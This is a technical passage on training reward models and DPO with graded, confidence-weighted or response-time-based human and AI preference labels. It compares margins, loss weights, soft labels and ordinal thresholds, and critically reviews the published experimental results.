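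With a separate button for each of the three meanings, developers would know which ties to train on. The extra buttons would probably also increase the total number of ties, as extra "no preference" options did with the potato chips, so tie rates from forms with different buttons are not comparable. Developers could check whether raters choose ties despite having a preference by running a pilot in which some raters get the tie buttons and others must choose a winner between the same answers. If A gets 50% in the first group, counting ties as half wins, but wins 70% of the forced choices in the second, some raters who prefer A are choosing ties.

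## Training on graded preferences

The Bradley-Terry and DPO losses don't account for the strength of a preference, so developers who want to use that information have to change the loss. They can multiply the loss by a weight, subtract a margin from the reward difference, replace the binary label with a probability, or train the model to predict which category the rater chose.

### Four changes to the loss

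Let d be the reward difference, r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻). In DPO, d is the expression inside σ, and the same algebra applies. The plain loss is −log σ(d). The negative of its gradient with respect to d, 1 − σ(d), measures how strongly training pushes the two scores apart. This push is 0.50 when the scores are equal, 0.12 at a difference of 2 and 0.007 at a difference of 5. It never reaches zero, so no finite d minimizes the loss for a single pair.

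A loss weight w multiplies the whole expression:

L = −w log σ(d), with push w(1 − σ(d))

Weighting a pair leaves the target unbounded. The weight only changes how much the pair influences the model compared with other pairs, so a weight of 3 has the same effect as entering the pair in the dataset three times.

A margin m shifts the loss curve sideways:

L = −log σ(d − m), with push 1 − σ(d − m)

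The margin raises the score difference d at which the loss is 0.69 from zero to m. Training still pushes the difference beyond m, because the gradient at d = m has a magnitude of 0.50 and no finite difference minimizes the loss.

A soft label p states the probability that y⁺ is better:

L = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d), with push p − σ(d)

The push is zero when σ(d) = p, so the score difference d has a finite target of log(p/(1 − p)). For a soft label of 0.75, the target is 1.10. If the difference is larger than that, the push is negative and training moves the scores back together.

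Ordinal regression applies the threshold model of a single rating to reward differences. If "slightly better" covers the differences between a lower threshold a and an upper threshold b, then

P(slightly better) = σ(b − d) − σ(a − d)

L = −log P(slightly better), with push σ(a − d) − σ(d − b)

The push is zero halfway between the thresholds. A little algebra turns this loss into

L = −log σ(d − a) − log σ(b − d) − log(1 − e^(a − b))

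The first term is a margin loss with margin a, which pushes the reward difference d above the lower threshold. The middle term is a reversed margin loss, which pushes d below the upper threshold. The last term grows as the thresholds approach each other, which keeps them apart. A margin loss alone therefore sets only a soft minimum for d, while ordinal regression also sets a maximum and learns both limits. The top category has no upper threshold, so its loss is an ordinary margin loss and d has no maximum.

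The table compares the losses on one pair labeled "slightly better". With thresholds of 0.5 and 1.7, ordinal regression has the same target as the soft label. The last column would apply if the model learned from many similar pairs and a quarter of the labels were "slightly better" for the other answer.

| Loss | Push at d = 0 | Push at d = 1.10 | Push at d = 3 | Target for one pair | Target with a quarter of labels reversed |
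|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | unbounded | 1.10 |
| Loss weight of 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | unbounded | 1.10 |
| Margin of 1 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.12 | unbounded | 1.78 |
| Soft label of 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.20 | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| Thresholds at 0.5 and 1.7 | 0.47 | 0 | −0.71 | 1.10 | 0.61 |

A margin of 1 pushes the scores of a "slightly better" pair further apart than the plain loss does. Margins distinguish strong preferences from weak ones only by pushing the scores of strong pairs even further apart, whereas soft labels and thresholds can also keep the scores of similar answers close together.

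When labels conflict, every target is finite. The plain loss recovers a difference of 1.10, which corresponds to the 75% of labels that favour the first answer. The margin raises this to 1.78, as if 86% favoured it. The soft label lowers it to 0.51, or 62.5%, because the same uncertainty enters twice, once through the raters' disagreement and again through the 0.75. A soft label of 0.75 gives the right difference if every rater reports "slightly better" for the first answer and means by this that three quarters of people would prefer it. Liu, Pan and colleagues propose writing this meaning into the instructions.

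Weighting the loss by preference strength changes the target reward difference when one side's preferences are stronger than the other's. Suppose 75% of labels say that A is much better, with a weight of 3, and 25% say that B is slightly better, with a weight of 1. The target is then log(2.25/0.25) = 2.20, the same as if 90% of raters preferred A. This is an error if the rewards are meant to predict choices, but it could be an advantage if they are meant to show how much an improvement matters, which Whitfill and Slocum measured by asking raters for an amount of money.

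### Which scale each loss assumes

Setting margins of 3, 2 and 1 for "much better", "better" and "slightly better" treats the categories as an interval scale. It also fixes the size of each step, because a reward difference of 1 already corresponds to a specific preference probability under Bradley-Terry. Using 3, 2 and 1 as loss weights instead assumes nothing about the distances between answers, but it does assume equal steps in how much each preference should count.

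Developers can choose unequal steps between grades. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes INF-ORM, a reward model whose developers had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade each pair and then assigned the grades values of 10, 3 and 1. The paper calls these values margins, but its formula multiplies the loss by them, so they work as loss weights. One "much better" pair counts as much as ten "slightly better" pairs. The labels give no reason to choose 10, 3 and 1 over 3, 2 and 1.

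Soft labels that are evenly spaced in probability can be unevenly spaced in reward. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of labels of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four strengths of preference. The corresponding target reward differences are 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62, so the step between the two strongest levels is two and a half times as large as the step between the two weakest.

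Learning thresholds from data requires assuming only that the categories are in order. The spacing between thresholds still depends on the logistic curve, as Bradley-Terry distances do. Using a single set of thresholds also means assuming that all raters divide the scale at the same points on every prompt. If a strict and a lenient rater contribute to the same dataset, the learned thresholds match neither rater's own.

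Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether the stated strengths contain any information. They took pairs from HelpSteer3 that had at least three raters, held out one rater's label, and kept the cases in which the others all favoured the same answer. The held-out rater agreed on the direction in 96.4% of 3,236 cases when the others' average strength was between 1 and 1.5, and in all 3,929 cases when it was above 1.5.

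Khorasani and colleagues conclude that stronger labels predict more reproducible preferences, but they do not conclude that the levels are evenly spaced. The first conclusion may be too strong, because NVIDIA had removed disputed pairs from the dataset. If NVIDIA applied the same two-point limit as for HelpSteer2-Preference, no pair could have labels of both −1 and 2, and the perfect agreement at higher strengths would result from the filter. A test on unfiltered labels would settle whether the conclusion holds.

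### Margins and weights in practice

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, introduced margins to reward modelling. Meta had collected over 1.4 million comparisons, each given one of four grades from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". It added a margin so that the reward model would score two answers further apart the more they differed. According to Afsharrad and colleagues, the margins Meta tried included 3, 2, 1 and 0. Meta found that a margin could improve the accuracy of its helpfulness model, especially on pairs whose answers were easy to tell apart.

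On Meta's own helpfulness data, the finished model picked the preferred answer in 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% of "better" pairs, 60.9% of "slightly better" pairs and 54.7% of the rest. Raters also agreed more on the clearer pairs. Meta argued that accuracy on clear pairs matters most for improving the chat model.

Meta removed the margin a year later, for Llama 3. Lambert attributes this to diminishing improvements after scaling. A plausible explanation is that a larger dataset makes the grades redundant, because a reward model can infer the distance between responses from the share of wins across many similar pairs.

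Meta still collected four grades. Liu, Pan and colleagues report that it merged the top two and discarded pairs with the lower two. The accuracy figures in *Llama 2* suggest a reason for discarding them, since a reward model learned little about the lowest grade. But accuracy on "slightly better" pairs was 60.9%, well above chance, so those labels contained some useful information. Discarding close pairs also leaves fewer of the conflicting labels that stop the plain loss from pushing the scores of similar answers apart.

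Filtering can also change which prompts remain. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes this problem in example answers to programming tasks rather than in preference data. When Meta kept only answers that a model rater gave perfect marks, benchmark results fell at first, mainly because the filter removed too many difficult prompts. Meta then revised answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed. Discarding close preferences could similarly remove the prompts on which good answers are hardest to tell apart.

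According to Afsharrad and colleagues, Apple's 2024 report on its foundation models instead describes turning each grade into a soft label.

HelpSteer2-Preference compares plain, margin and weighted losses most directly. Wang and colleagues used the preference strengths 1, 2 and 3 as margins in one loss and as weights in another, which they called "Scaled Bradley-Terry". They trained reward models starting from a general language model and from their regression model, which already predicted helpfulness ratings. They also trained language models with the DPO version of each loss.

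| Loss | RewardBench, from language model | RewardBench, from regression model | DPO: MT-Bench (out of 10) | DPO: AlpacaEval 2.0 | DPO: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5% | 92.7% | 8.66 | 40.4% | 52.8% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% | 8.58 | 41.1% | 52.6% |
| Loss weight | 92.7% | 93.7% | 8.74 | 41.0% | 52.9% |

Loss weights gave the best reward model from either starting point. The regression model alone scored 93.0%, and further training with the plain or margin loss did not improve it. Wang and colleagues point out that using a margin assumes the scores should differ by at least the stated preference strength, whereas using weights does not. If that assumption is wrong for many pairs, a margin distorts the scores, while a weight still gives the clearest preferences more influence on training.

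The DPO results do not show which of the three losses is best. The Arena-Hard scores have a margin of error of about 2.7 points and the AlpacaEval scores a standard error of about 1.7, both far larger than the differences between the three models. On Arena-Hard, all three scored below the model they started from, which scored 55.7%. Reinforcement learning with the team's best reward model reached 58.6% with one algorithm and 85.0% with another, so the choice of algorithm mattered far more than the use of grades.

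*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), which calculated the strength of each preference instead of asking raters for it, shows a danger of unbounded targets. On the strongest preferences, the training loss fell quickly while the loss on new pairs rose, a sign that the reward model was fitting details that did not generalise. Soft labels slowed the fall in the training loss and appeared to help. Margins alone brought only minor gains on these pairs, whose answers already differed a lot, but combining them with soft labels was particularly effective. Adding margins to the whole dataset also improved the reward model.

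More recent DPO experiments suggest that fixed margins help little on their own. Khorasani and colleagues trained two sizes of Llama on HelpSteer3 and used a reward model to compare their answers to 800 prompts with those of plain DPO. With margins proportional to the stated strength of preference, the 1-billion-parameter model won 50.6% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 47.2% to 53.9%) and the 8-billion-parameter model won 54.8% (51.4% to 58.2%), where 50% would mean no difference.

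Their own method also lets the amount of noise vary between prompts:

L = −log σ((d − τk) / q(x))

Here k is the stated strength from 1 to 3, τ sets the size of the margins, and q(x) is a scale that a small network predicts from the prompt. A large q(x) makes the loss less sensitive to whether the pair has reached its margin. The scale can't be estimated separately for each prompt because most prompts have only one pair of answers. To fit the network, Khorasani and colleagues first train five auxiliary models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and compare each model's reward differences on the remaining prompts with the margins.

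The best version also divides each answer's log-probability ratio by its length. With the larger model, it beat plain DPO in 65.3% of comparisons. When Khorasani and colleagues kept the margins and the length correction but set the learned scale q(x) to 1 for every prompt, the win rate fell to 56.6%. SimPO, an existing method that corrects for length but ignores strength of preference, reached 58.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the learned scale, not the grades. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the learned scale may reflect errors in the auxiliary models as well as uncertainty among raters.

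Lambert writes that the strength of preferences has improved training in some projects, but that its use has not become standard.

### Learning the thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues object that margins, weights and soft labels all modify a model of binary choices without modeling how a person arrives at "slightly better". They instead use the ordered-logit model, the logistic counterpart of ordered probit. They apply it to the seven levels of HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, from −3 to 3, so six thresholds divide the range of reward differences into seven segments. The segment around zero corresponds to ties. With only one threshold on each side of zero, this would be the Rao-Kupper model.

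Because training adjusts the reward model and the thresholds together, it can lower the loss just by stretching the scale. If the rewards of two answers differ by 1.1 and the thresholds for the correct category are 0.5 and 1.7, the loss is 1.23. Doubling all three numbers reduces it to 0.62, and multiplying them by ten reduces it to 0.005, although the model has learned nothing new about the answers. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair falls in its correct category, stretching the scale always lowers the loss, so there is no finite best solution.

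Mislabelled pairs limit this growth only if the model fails to fit them, because the loss on a pair in the wrong segment rises as the scale stretches. A large model can fit nearly every training pair, including the mislabelled ones, so Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. Without it, the thresholds and rewards kept growing throughout training. The thresholds settled early with λ at 1. With λ at 0.1, they moved in sudden jumps before settling, and the team excluded models saved during those jumps from its evaluation.

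The penalty weakens the claim that this method learns all its parameters from data. Afsharrad and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 10 and chose different ones for different models and datasets. The data determine the relative spacing of the thresholds, but λ affects the overall size of the rewards.

They also compare symmetric and asymmetric thresholds. In the symmetric version, the thresholds for "B is better" mirror those for "A is better", which leaves three numbers to learn instead of six. Symmetry follows if swapping the answers only swaps the labels. Raters may not behave this way, since those for HelpSteer2-Preference favoured the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models might have written more of the second answers, but Wang and colleagues also think raters may have favoured whichever answer they read last.

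A third version replaces the likelihood with an all-threshold loss, which sums separate penalties for the six thresholds. The loss is therefore much larger when a difference lies three levels away from the label than when it lies one level away. This version does not assign a probability to each category.

### How well learned thresholds work

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B) on each of the two datasets. They tested the reward models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, another set of tasks in which a reward model must pick the better answer. The table gives the average over the six combinations of language model and dataset.

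| Training method | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric | 63.8% | 78.5% |
| Loss weights | 62.0% | 76.8% |
| Margins | 62.8% | 75.4% |
| All-threshold loss | 60.7% | 75.3% |
| Ordered logit, asymmetric | 60.1% | 75.1% |
| Soft labels | 59.9% | 73.8% |

The symmetric version has the highest average on both tests, but it beats the best of the three simpler methods in only 7 of the 12 combinations of language model, dataset and test. It leads by 0.2 to 4.1 points in those seven and trails by 0.6 to 3.9 points in the other five. This is a demanding comparison, because a developer would not know in advance which of the simpler methods would do best. On average, the symmetric version leads each of them by about 2 to 4 points.

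The other two ordinal methods do no better on average than margins or loss weights, so it is harder to credit the result to ordinal regression in general. Afsharrad and colleagues interpret the better results with symmetric thresholds as evidence that people's preferences are symmetric. But the symmetric and asymmetric versions differ by only three numbers in models with billions of parameters, so unstable training may explain more of the gap. One asymmetric model scored 33.6% on RM-Bench's programming tasks, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

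The main comparison omits plain Bradley-Terry training, so it does not show how much any of the methods gains from the grades. A separate analysis of Llama trained on HelpSteer2 includes it. On RewardBench, the plain model ranked 433 pairs wrongly and the symmetric ordinal model ranked 282 wrongly, 35% fewer.

In the same analysis, the average size of an error, measured as the amount by which the worse answer outscores the better one, fell by 87%, from 3.83 to 0.50. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the ordinal model's mistakes are less confident, which would make it safer for reinforcement learning. But dividing every reward by ten would shrink all errors by 90% without changing any ranking. The ordinal model's penalty on thresholds keeps its rewards within a few points of zero, while the plain model had no such restraint. A fair comparison would divide each model's errors by the typical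 difference between its scores. The fall in the number of errors is stronger evidence because it does not depend on scale.

Ordinal models can also predict how strong a preference is. For Llama trained on HelpSteer3, the predicted level matched the raters' label exactly in about 55% of new pairs and came within one level in about 85%. The figures were much lower on HelpSteer2. The next table compares these results with those for simpler reward models, to which Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds after training. The last row is a rough baseline calculated from the share of each label in HelpSteer2-Preference.

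| Method, on 448 new HelpSteer2 pairs | Exact level | Within one level |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric ordered logit | 29.7% | 72.5% |
| Margins, thresholds fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft labels, thresholds fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Loss weights, thresholds fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Always predicting a tie | about 22% | about 55% |

The ordinal model beats the constant guess, but not by much at predicting exact levels. It predicted the exact level for 60.2% of the pairs it had trained on, so much of what it learned about strength did not carry over to new pairs. The three models with thresholds fitted afterwards did worse than always predicting a tie, which suggests that the fitting itself failed. The gap between the methods is therefore weak evidence for the value of learning thresholds and rewards together, although Afsharrad and colleagues argue that it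 shows this value.

### What happens when the grades are wrong

Afsharrad and colleagues also damaged the labels on purpose in two tests. In one, they moved a share of the HelpSteer2 labels by one level in a random direction. In the other, they replaced labels with random ones. They trained the symmetric version on Llama each time, and the table gives its average RewardBench score.

| Share of labels changed | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
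|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every label by one level, with up and down equally likely, did no measurable harm. These moves added no systematic bias, although Afsharrad and colleagues call them "systematic shift noise" and suggest that the thresholds absorb systematic bias. Moving every label one level towards zero would better imitate a strict rater.

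The test was also mild, because moving a label by one level never turns a win for A into a win for B. A "slightly better" becomes either a tie or a "better". Except for pairs originally labeled as ties, each pair kept the right winner or became a tie, so a method that ignores strength might have done just as well. Random replacement does reverse winners, and accuracy fell from the first step.

The scores in the middle column also suggest how much results vary from run to run. Accuracy on the reasoning tasks was 80.4% with the original labels, 72.6% with three quarters of the labels moved, and 88.1% with all of them moved. Damaged labels are unlikely to improve reasoning, so most of this variation is probably chance. Differences of one or two points between methods that were each trained once are therefore weak evidence that one loss is better.

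### Asking which preference is stronger

Another way to avoid assigning numbers to "slightly better" and "much better" is to compare preferences with each other. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose showing a rater two pairs of answers, each with a known winner, and asking in which pair the winner's lead is larger. The reward difference of the weaker preference then becomes the margin for the stronger one:

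L = −log σ(d_strong − d_weak)

Training treats d_weak as a fixed number so that the model can't lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Chittepu and colleagues also keep the margin between zero and a set maximum, because unlimited margins made training unstable. The margins come from the model's own scores, so no one has to decide how many units "better" represents.

They tested a version of DPO on UltraFeedback, using the scores that model raters had given each answer to determine which preferences were stronger. They limited the number of labels by using about two comparisons per preference. When they compared every preference with two weaker ones, the trained model identified the preferred answer about 8 percentage points more often than the best baseline. The baselines included a version of DPO that used the score differences as margins. Comparisons derived from scores cannot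 contain more information than the scores, so the gain must come from how the loss uses that information.

Pairing preferences at random produced less accurate recognition but better answers from the model. Only the stronger preference in each pair affects the model directly, and a strong preference is more often the stronger of its pair, so random pairing works like a loss weight that rises with strength. Chittepu and colleagues tested only random pairing when a language model judged which preference was stronger, and it improved only the quality of the answers.

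They did not test the method with human raters, who may find it hard to compare preferences across unrelated prompts. In research on other kinds of rating, relative judgements were more reliable than scores, but the raters compared single items, not differences between items from unrelated tasks.

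## Weighting by rater certainty

A rater's grade records how much better one answer seems, but not how likely the rater is to be wrong. Developers may want to know both, since a label should arguably count for less when the rater is unsure of it.

### Strength and certainty

How strongly a rater prefers one response is separate from how certain the rater is about that preference. Someone who compares two copies of a recipe, one with a spelling mistake, can be certain that the clean copy is only slightly better. Someone who compares two answers to a legal question may think that the first is far better if the court case it cites is real and far worse if the model invented it, without knowing which is true.

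Suppose a rater's belief about the true difference between two answers follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The mean is the strength of the preference, and the certainty is

P(A is better) = Φ(m / s)

For the recipes, m might be 0.2 and s 0.05, which makes the rater 99.997% certain. For the legal answers, m might be 2 and s 4, so the expected difference is ten times as large but the rater is only 69% certain.

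A scale that runs from "definitely A" through "probably A" and "probably B" to "definitely B" mixes certainty with strength of preference. Its labels describe certainty, but some raters will use "definitely" to mean "much better", and a developer who converts "definitely" into a large margin treats it the same way. The recipe rater should answer "definitely A", but a margin of 3 would then train the reward model to treat a spelling mistake as a serious flaw. The lowest grade in *Llama 2*, "negligibly better / unsure", had the same problem because it combined tiny differences with doubtful ones. MultiPref asked separately whether a preference was clear or slight and how confident the rater was.

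A developer with both numbers can use strength to set the target for the reward difference and certainty to set the loss weight. If weights run from 0 for a coin flip to 1 for certainty, the recipe pair would get a weight near 1 and a soft label of 0.55, which corresponds to a target of 0.2. The legal pair would get a weight of only 0.38 but a soft label of 0.88, which corresponds to a target of 2. The Bradley-Terry model can't make this distinction by itself, because its judgement noise is the same for every pair.

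### Whether confidence can be trusted

A rater's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often they are right, so 80% of the labels they give with 80% confidence should be correct. For preferences, "correct" could mean that the rater would choose the same answer next week, that most other raters would agree, or that the answer really is more accurate. A rater who is certain that they prefer one answer may be right about their own taste but wrong about what most other raters would choose. If the form's only question is "How confident are you?", the rater can't tell which kind of correctness to estimate.

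Miscalibrated confidence can badly distort a weighted vote. When raters judge independently and one answer is correct, the best way to combine their votes is to weight each by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is that rater's chance of being right. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and can outvote five raters who are right 60% of the time, with weights of 0.41 each. If a rater who claims 90% is really right 70% of the time, the proper weight is 0.85, so weighting by the claim gives them 2.6 times the influence they should have.

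In 2012 the psychologist Asher Koriat studied a simple form of confidence weighting. He paired people who had answered the same questions separately and took the more confident person's answer each time. This worked better than relying on the better member of the pair when most people were right, but worse when most people were wrong. Koriat argues that confidence tracks how many others would give the same answer, not whether the answer is true. People draw on widely shared considerations and feel sure when these all support the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

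Keeping only the labels that raters feel confident about could lower the share of correct ones, for example when a fluent answer rests on an invented reference. Suppose 70% of raters miss the problem and 80% of them feel confident, while 60% of those who spot it feel confident. Filtering then lowers the share of correct labels from 30% to 24%. If 70% had spotted the problem instead, and 80% of them and 60% of the others felt confident, filtering would have raised the share from 70% to 76%. In both cases the filter strengthens the majority view because raters in the majority are more often confident.

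People also differ in how they report confidence. In 2013 Satoshi Oyama and colleagues studied crowdworkers who labelled images and answered questions with two options. Some workers were overconfident, some were underconfident, and some judged their own reliability well. The team therefore estimated how each worker used the confidence scale while inferring the true labels, which made the combined labels more accurate. The method needs many labels from each person, with enough variety in their confidence. MultiPref has about 184 labels per rater, but the average rater marked only seven or eight as doubtful.

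### Dropping unsure labels on MultiPref

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) used MultiPref's confidence labels as a baseline for RGPO, their method of estimating how reliable each rater is. Raters had marked 68.9% of the 41,844 labels "absolutely confident", 27.0% "fairly confident", 3.4% "not confident" and 0.7% "random guess".

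Raters' reported certainty is a poor guide to whether other raters agree. Raters favoured opposite answers on 39% of MultiPref's comparisons. That is about 4,000 comparisons, each with at least one dissenting label, but raters expressed doubt about only 1,712 labels in the whole dataset. Most dissenting labels must therefore have come from raters who were fairly or absolutely confident. These raters may have been right about their own tastes, but a developer who uses their confidence to predict what other people prefer will trust it too much.

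Huang and colleagues removed the 1,712 labels marked "not confident" or "random guess", combined the rest, giving each an equal vote, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO. They then compared its answers with those of older GPT-4 models on two sets of prompts. The length-controlled win rate corrects for model raters' tendency to favour longer answers.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
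|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 31.61% | 30.28% | 36.90% |
| DPO on all labels | 39.51% | 35.55% | 43.70% |
| DPO without unsure labels | 38.67% | 36.08% | 45.20% |

Two scores rose and one fell, which could happen if the filtered model wrote slightly shorter answers. All three changes are small. The 1.5-point gain on Arena-Hard equals seven or eight of its 500 prompts, and the loss in raw win rate equals about seven of AlpacaEval's 805. With a single random seed, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

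The filter also changed very little. It removed 4% of the labels, which can have affected at most 16% of the pairs, and a pair that lost one label usually kept three others, often with the same winner. The run therefore tests only the effect of discarding the few labels whose raters said they were unsure. Giving "absolutely confident" labels more weight than "fairly confident" ones would affect far more of the data, and the run does not test whether that is justified.

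### Response times

Raters who decide quickly often have a clear preference, and a computer can record the time without asking them anything. Several recent methods try to turn this time into a measure of strength. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a diffusion model, in which evidence for A or B builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a boundary and the person decides. If u is the difference in value between the options and a is the distance to either boundary, then

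P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2au))

average decision time = (a / u) tanh(au)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as au grows. When u is 0, the average time is a². The choice formula is Bradley-Terry with a reward difference of 2au. The table shows both formulas for a = 1.

| Difference in value (u) | Share choosing A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
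| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Between the last two rows, the choices hardly change but the time halves. Response times can therefore measure strong preferences, where choices are nearly unanimous and leave the distance uncertain. Li and colleagues code a choice of A as 1 and of B as −1, then divide the average choice by the average decision time, which gives exactly u/a. In their analysis, response times added a lot of information about strong preferences and little about weak ones.

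A rater can also decide slowly out of caution. A rater with a = 2 and u = 1 chooses A 98.2% of the time, as does a less cautious rater in the table, but takes four times as long, averaging 1.93 units of time. Comparing raw times from different people would therefore confuse caution with weak preference.

Li and colleagues fitted the diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of human choices, then simulated new choices and response times. For the same total answering time, their method identified a participant's best option more reliably than a method using choices alone. But the simulated response times came from the diffusion model, so the result shows how much response times could help if people behave as the model assumes.

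Dividing one average by another requires several answers to the same question, but most preference datasets have one rater per pair. Two later papers address this by learning across different pairs. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) fits a function that predicts the ratio of expected choice to expected time for any pair. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a loss in which small errors in the predicted times do not bias the learned rewards.

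Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, assume less. They require only that, within a group of similar comparisons by the same rater, faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences. For two comparisons with reward differences d_fast and d_slow, each measured in favour of the chosen answer, their loss is

L = −log( e^(d_fast) / (e^(d_fast) + e^(d_slow) + 1) ) − log σ(d_slow)

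The first term is smallest when the faster choice has the larger reward difference, and the second is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for the slower choice. A comparison with no partner uses only the Bradley-Terry loss. Like the method of Chittepu and colleagues, this method ranks preferences by strength without assigning numbers to them.

On simulated data, the method matched Bradley-Terry with 61–83% as many comparisons, but its advantage depended on keeping raters separate. When the simulated times came from a diffusion model and five groups of raters worked at different speeds, the method's accuracy was 77.7%, against 76.3% for Bradley-Terry. Ranking the times of all the groups together lowered the method's accuracy to 69.9%.

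Kaufmann and colleagues then used real response times from MultiPref, comparing only times from the same rater and for texts of similar length. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, repeated each experiment 30 times, and tested the models on held-out MultiPref pairs and on RewardBench 2.

| Information about strength | MultiPref | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 70.9% | 52.6% |
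| Random order | 72.2% | 47.7% |
| Response time | 72.4% | 47.2% |
| Stated strength (clear or slight) | 73.9% | 53.2% |

On both tests, real response times did about as well as a random order, so they contained no useful information about strength. Both rankings beat Bradley-Terry on MultiPref only because the Bradley-Terry model had trained for too long. With two passes through the data instead of three, it reached 74.2%, higher than every other figure in the MultiPref column. Stated strength's lead on RewardBench 2 was not statistically significant.

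MultiPref was a hard test for response times because the recorded time also covered written justifications and questions about helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. It also included reading time. At 240 words a minute, the two answers about necklaces take about 100 seconds to read, which would easily hide a difference of a second or two in decision time. A rater who skims both answers is also fast, so this method would treat careless labels as strong preferences. Forms that timed only the interval between finishing reading and choosing would test response times more fairly.

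Response time can be checked for calibration only after someone converts it into a probability. Developers could show raters the same pairs again a few days later and check whether they repeat their quick choices more often than their slow ones.

### Probabilities from model raters

A language model that rates answers gives a probability along with its verdict. In a 2023 study of replacing human feedback with AI feedback, a team at Google asked a model which of two summaries was better and compared the probabilities it assigned to the replies "1" and "2". To offset order effects, they asked again with the summaries reversed, averaged the results, and trained a reward model on the average as a soft label. If the model gives summary A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 30% when it comes second, the soft label for A is 0.6.

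In 2024 Hiroki Furuta and colleagues proposed another way to use such labels in DPO. With p for the soft label and Δ for the expression inside σ in the DPO loss, theirs is

L = −log σ((2p − 1)Δ)

A pair with p = 0.5 has no effect on training, and a pair with p = 1 has its usual effect. At Δ = 0, Furuta's loss, an ordinary soft label and a loss weight of 2p − 1 all push the answers apart equally, by 0.25 when p is 0.75. Their effects differ later in training. At Δ = 3, the soft label pulls the answers back together (−0.20), while Furuta's loss still pushes them apart by 0.09 and the loss weight by 0.02. In experiments with labels from AI raters, Furuta and colleagues got better answers with their loss than with binary labels, especially when most labels had only moderate confidence.

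Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use 2p − 1 as a loss weight. Their raters are very small models, one with 125 million parameters and one with half a billion. They gave each a layer that outputs a score and trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on 30% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, using the human labels. The small model then labelled the other 70%. Its confidence in a label was

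C = 2σ(s⁺ − s⁻) − 1

where s⁺ is the score of the answer it chose and s⁻ is the score of the other. Equal scores give a confidence of 0, and a large gap gives nearly 1.

Before trying weights, they trained larger models with DPO on only the most confident labels. The table averages results for HH-RLHF's harmlessness data, its helpfulness data and the two combined.

| Labels used to train the larger model | OPT-1.3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
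|---|---|---|
| Small model's labels, most confident 30% | 70.0% | 66.9% |
| Most confident 50% | 67.8% | 64.0% |
| Most confident 75% | 67.3% | 61.0% |
| All the small model's labels | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Human labels | 65.7% | 60.4% |

The percentages are "gold reward accuracy", the share of prompts on which a separate, stronger reward model scores the trained model's answer above one from the same model before preference training. An accuracy of 50% would mean no improvement. This measure can show that training moved the answers towards those the stronger reward model scores highly, but not whether people would like them more. It also can't show how large the improvement is, because a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 10. If the small rater and the stronger reward model both overvalue the same style, adopting that style raises the accuracy too. The comparison with human labels is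 harder to interpret because the model "before preference training" had already been trained on the preferred answers, so the baseline depended on whose labels the team used.

The human baseline also varies within the paper. On the combined data, it is 64.4% for OPT-1.3B and 61.8% for Qwen2.5-7B in the filtering experiment, but 71.5% and 71.1% in another experiment that appears to have the same set-up. The most confident 30% scored 67.7% and 71.3%, clearly beating the lower baselines but not the higher ones. Each figure comes from a single training run.

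A small model's labels could still plausibly be better than the human labels it learned from. HH-RLHF's labels are noisy, as Wu's check with new raters showed. A small model can't memorise thousands of individual mistakes, so it mostly learns patterns that many labels share, and it is most confident where those patterns are clear. Training on the human labels for the same 30% of pairs would show whether the gain comes from cleaner labels or from selecting easier pairs.

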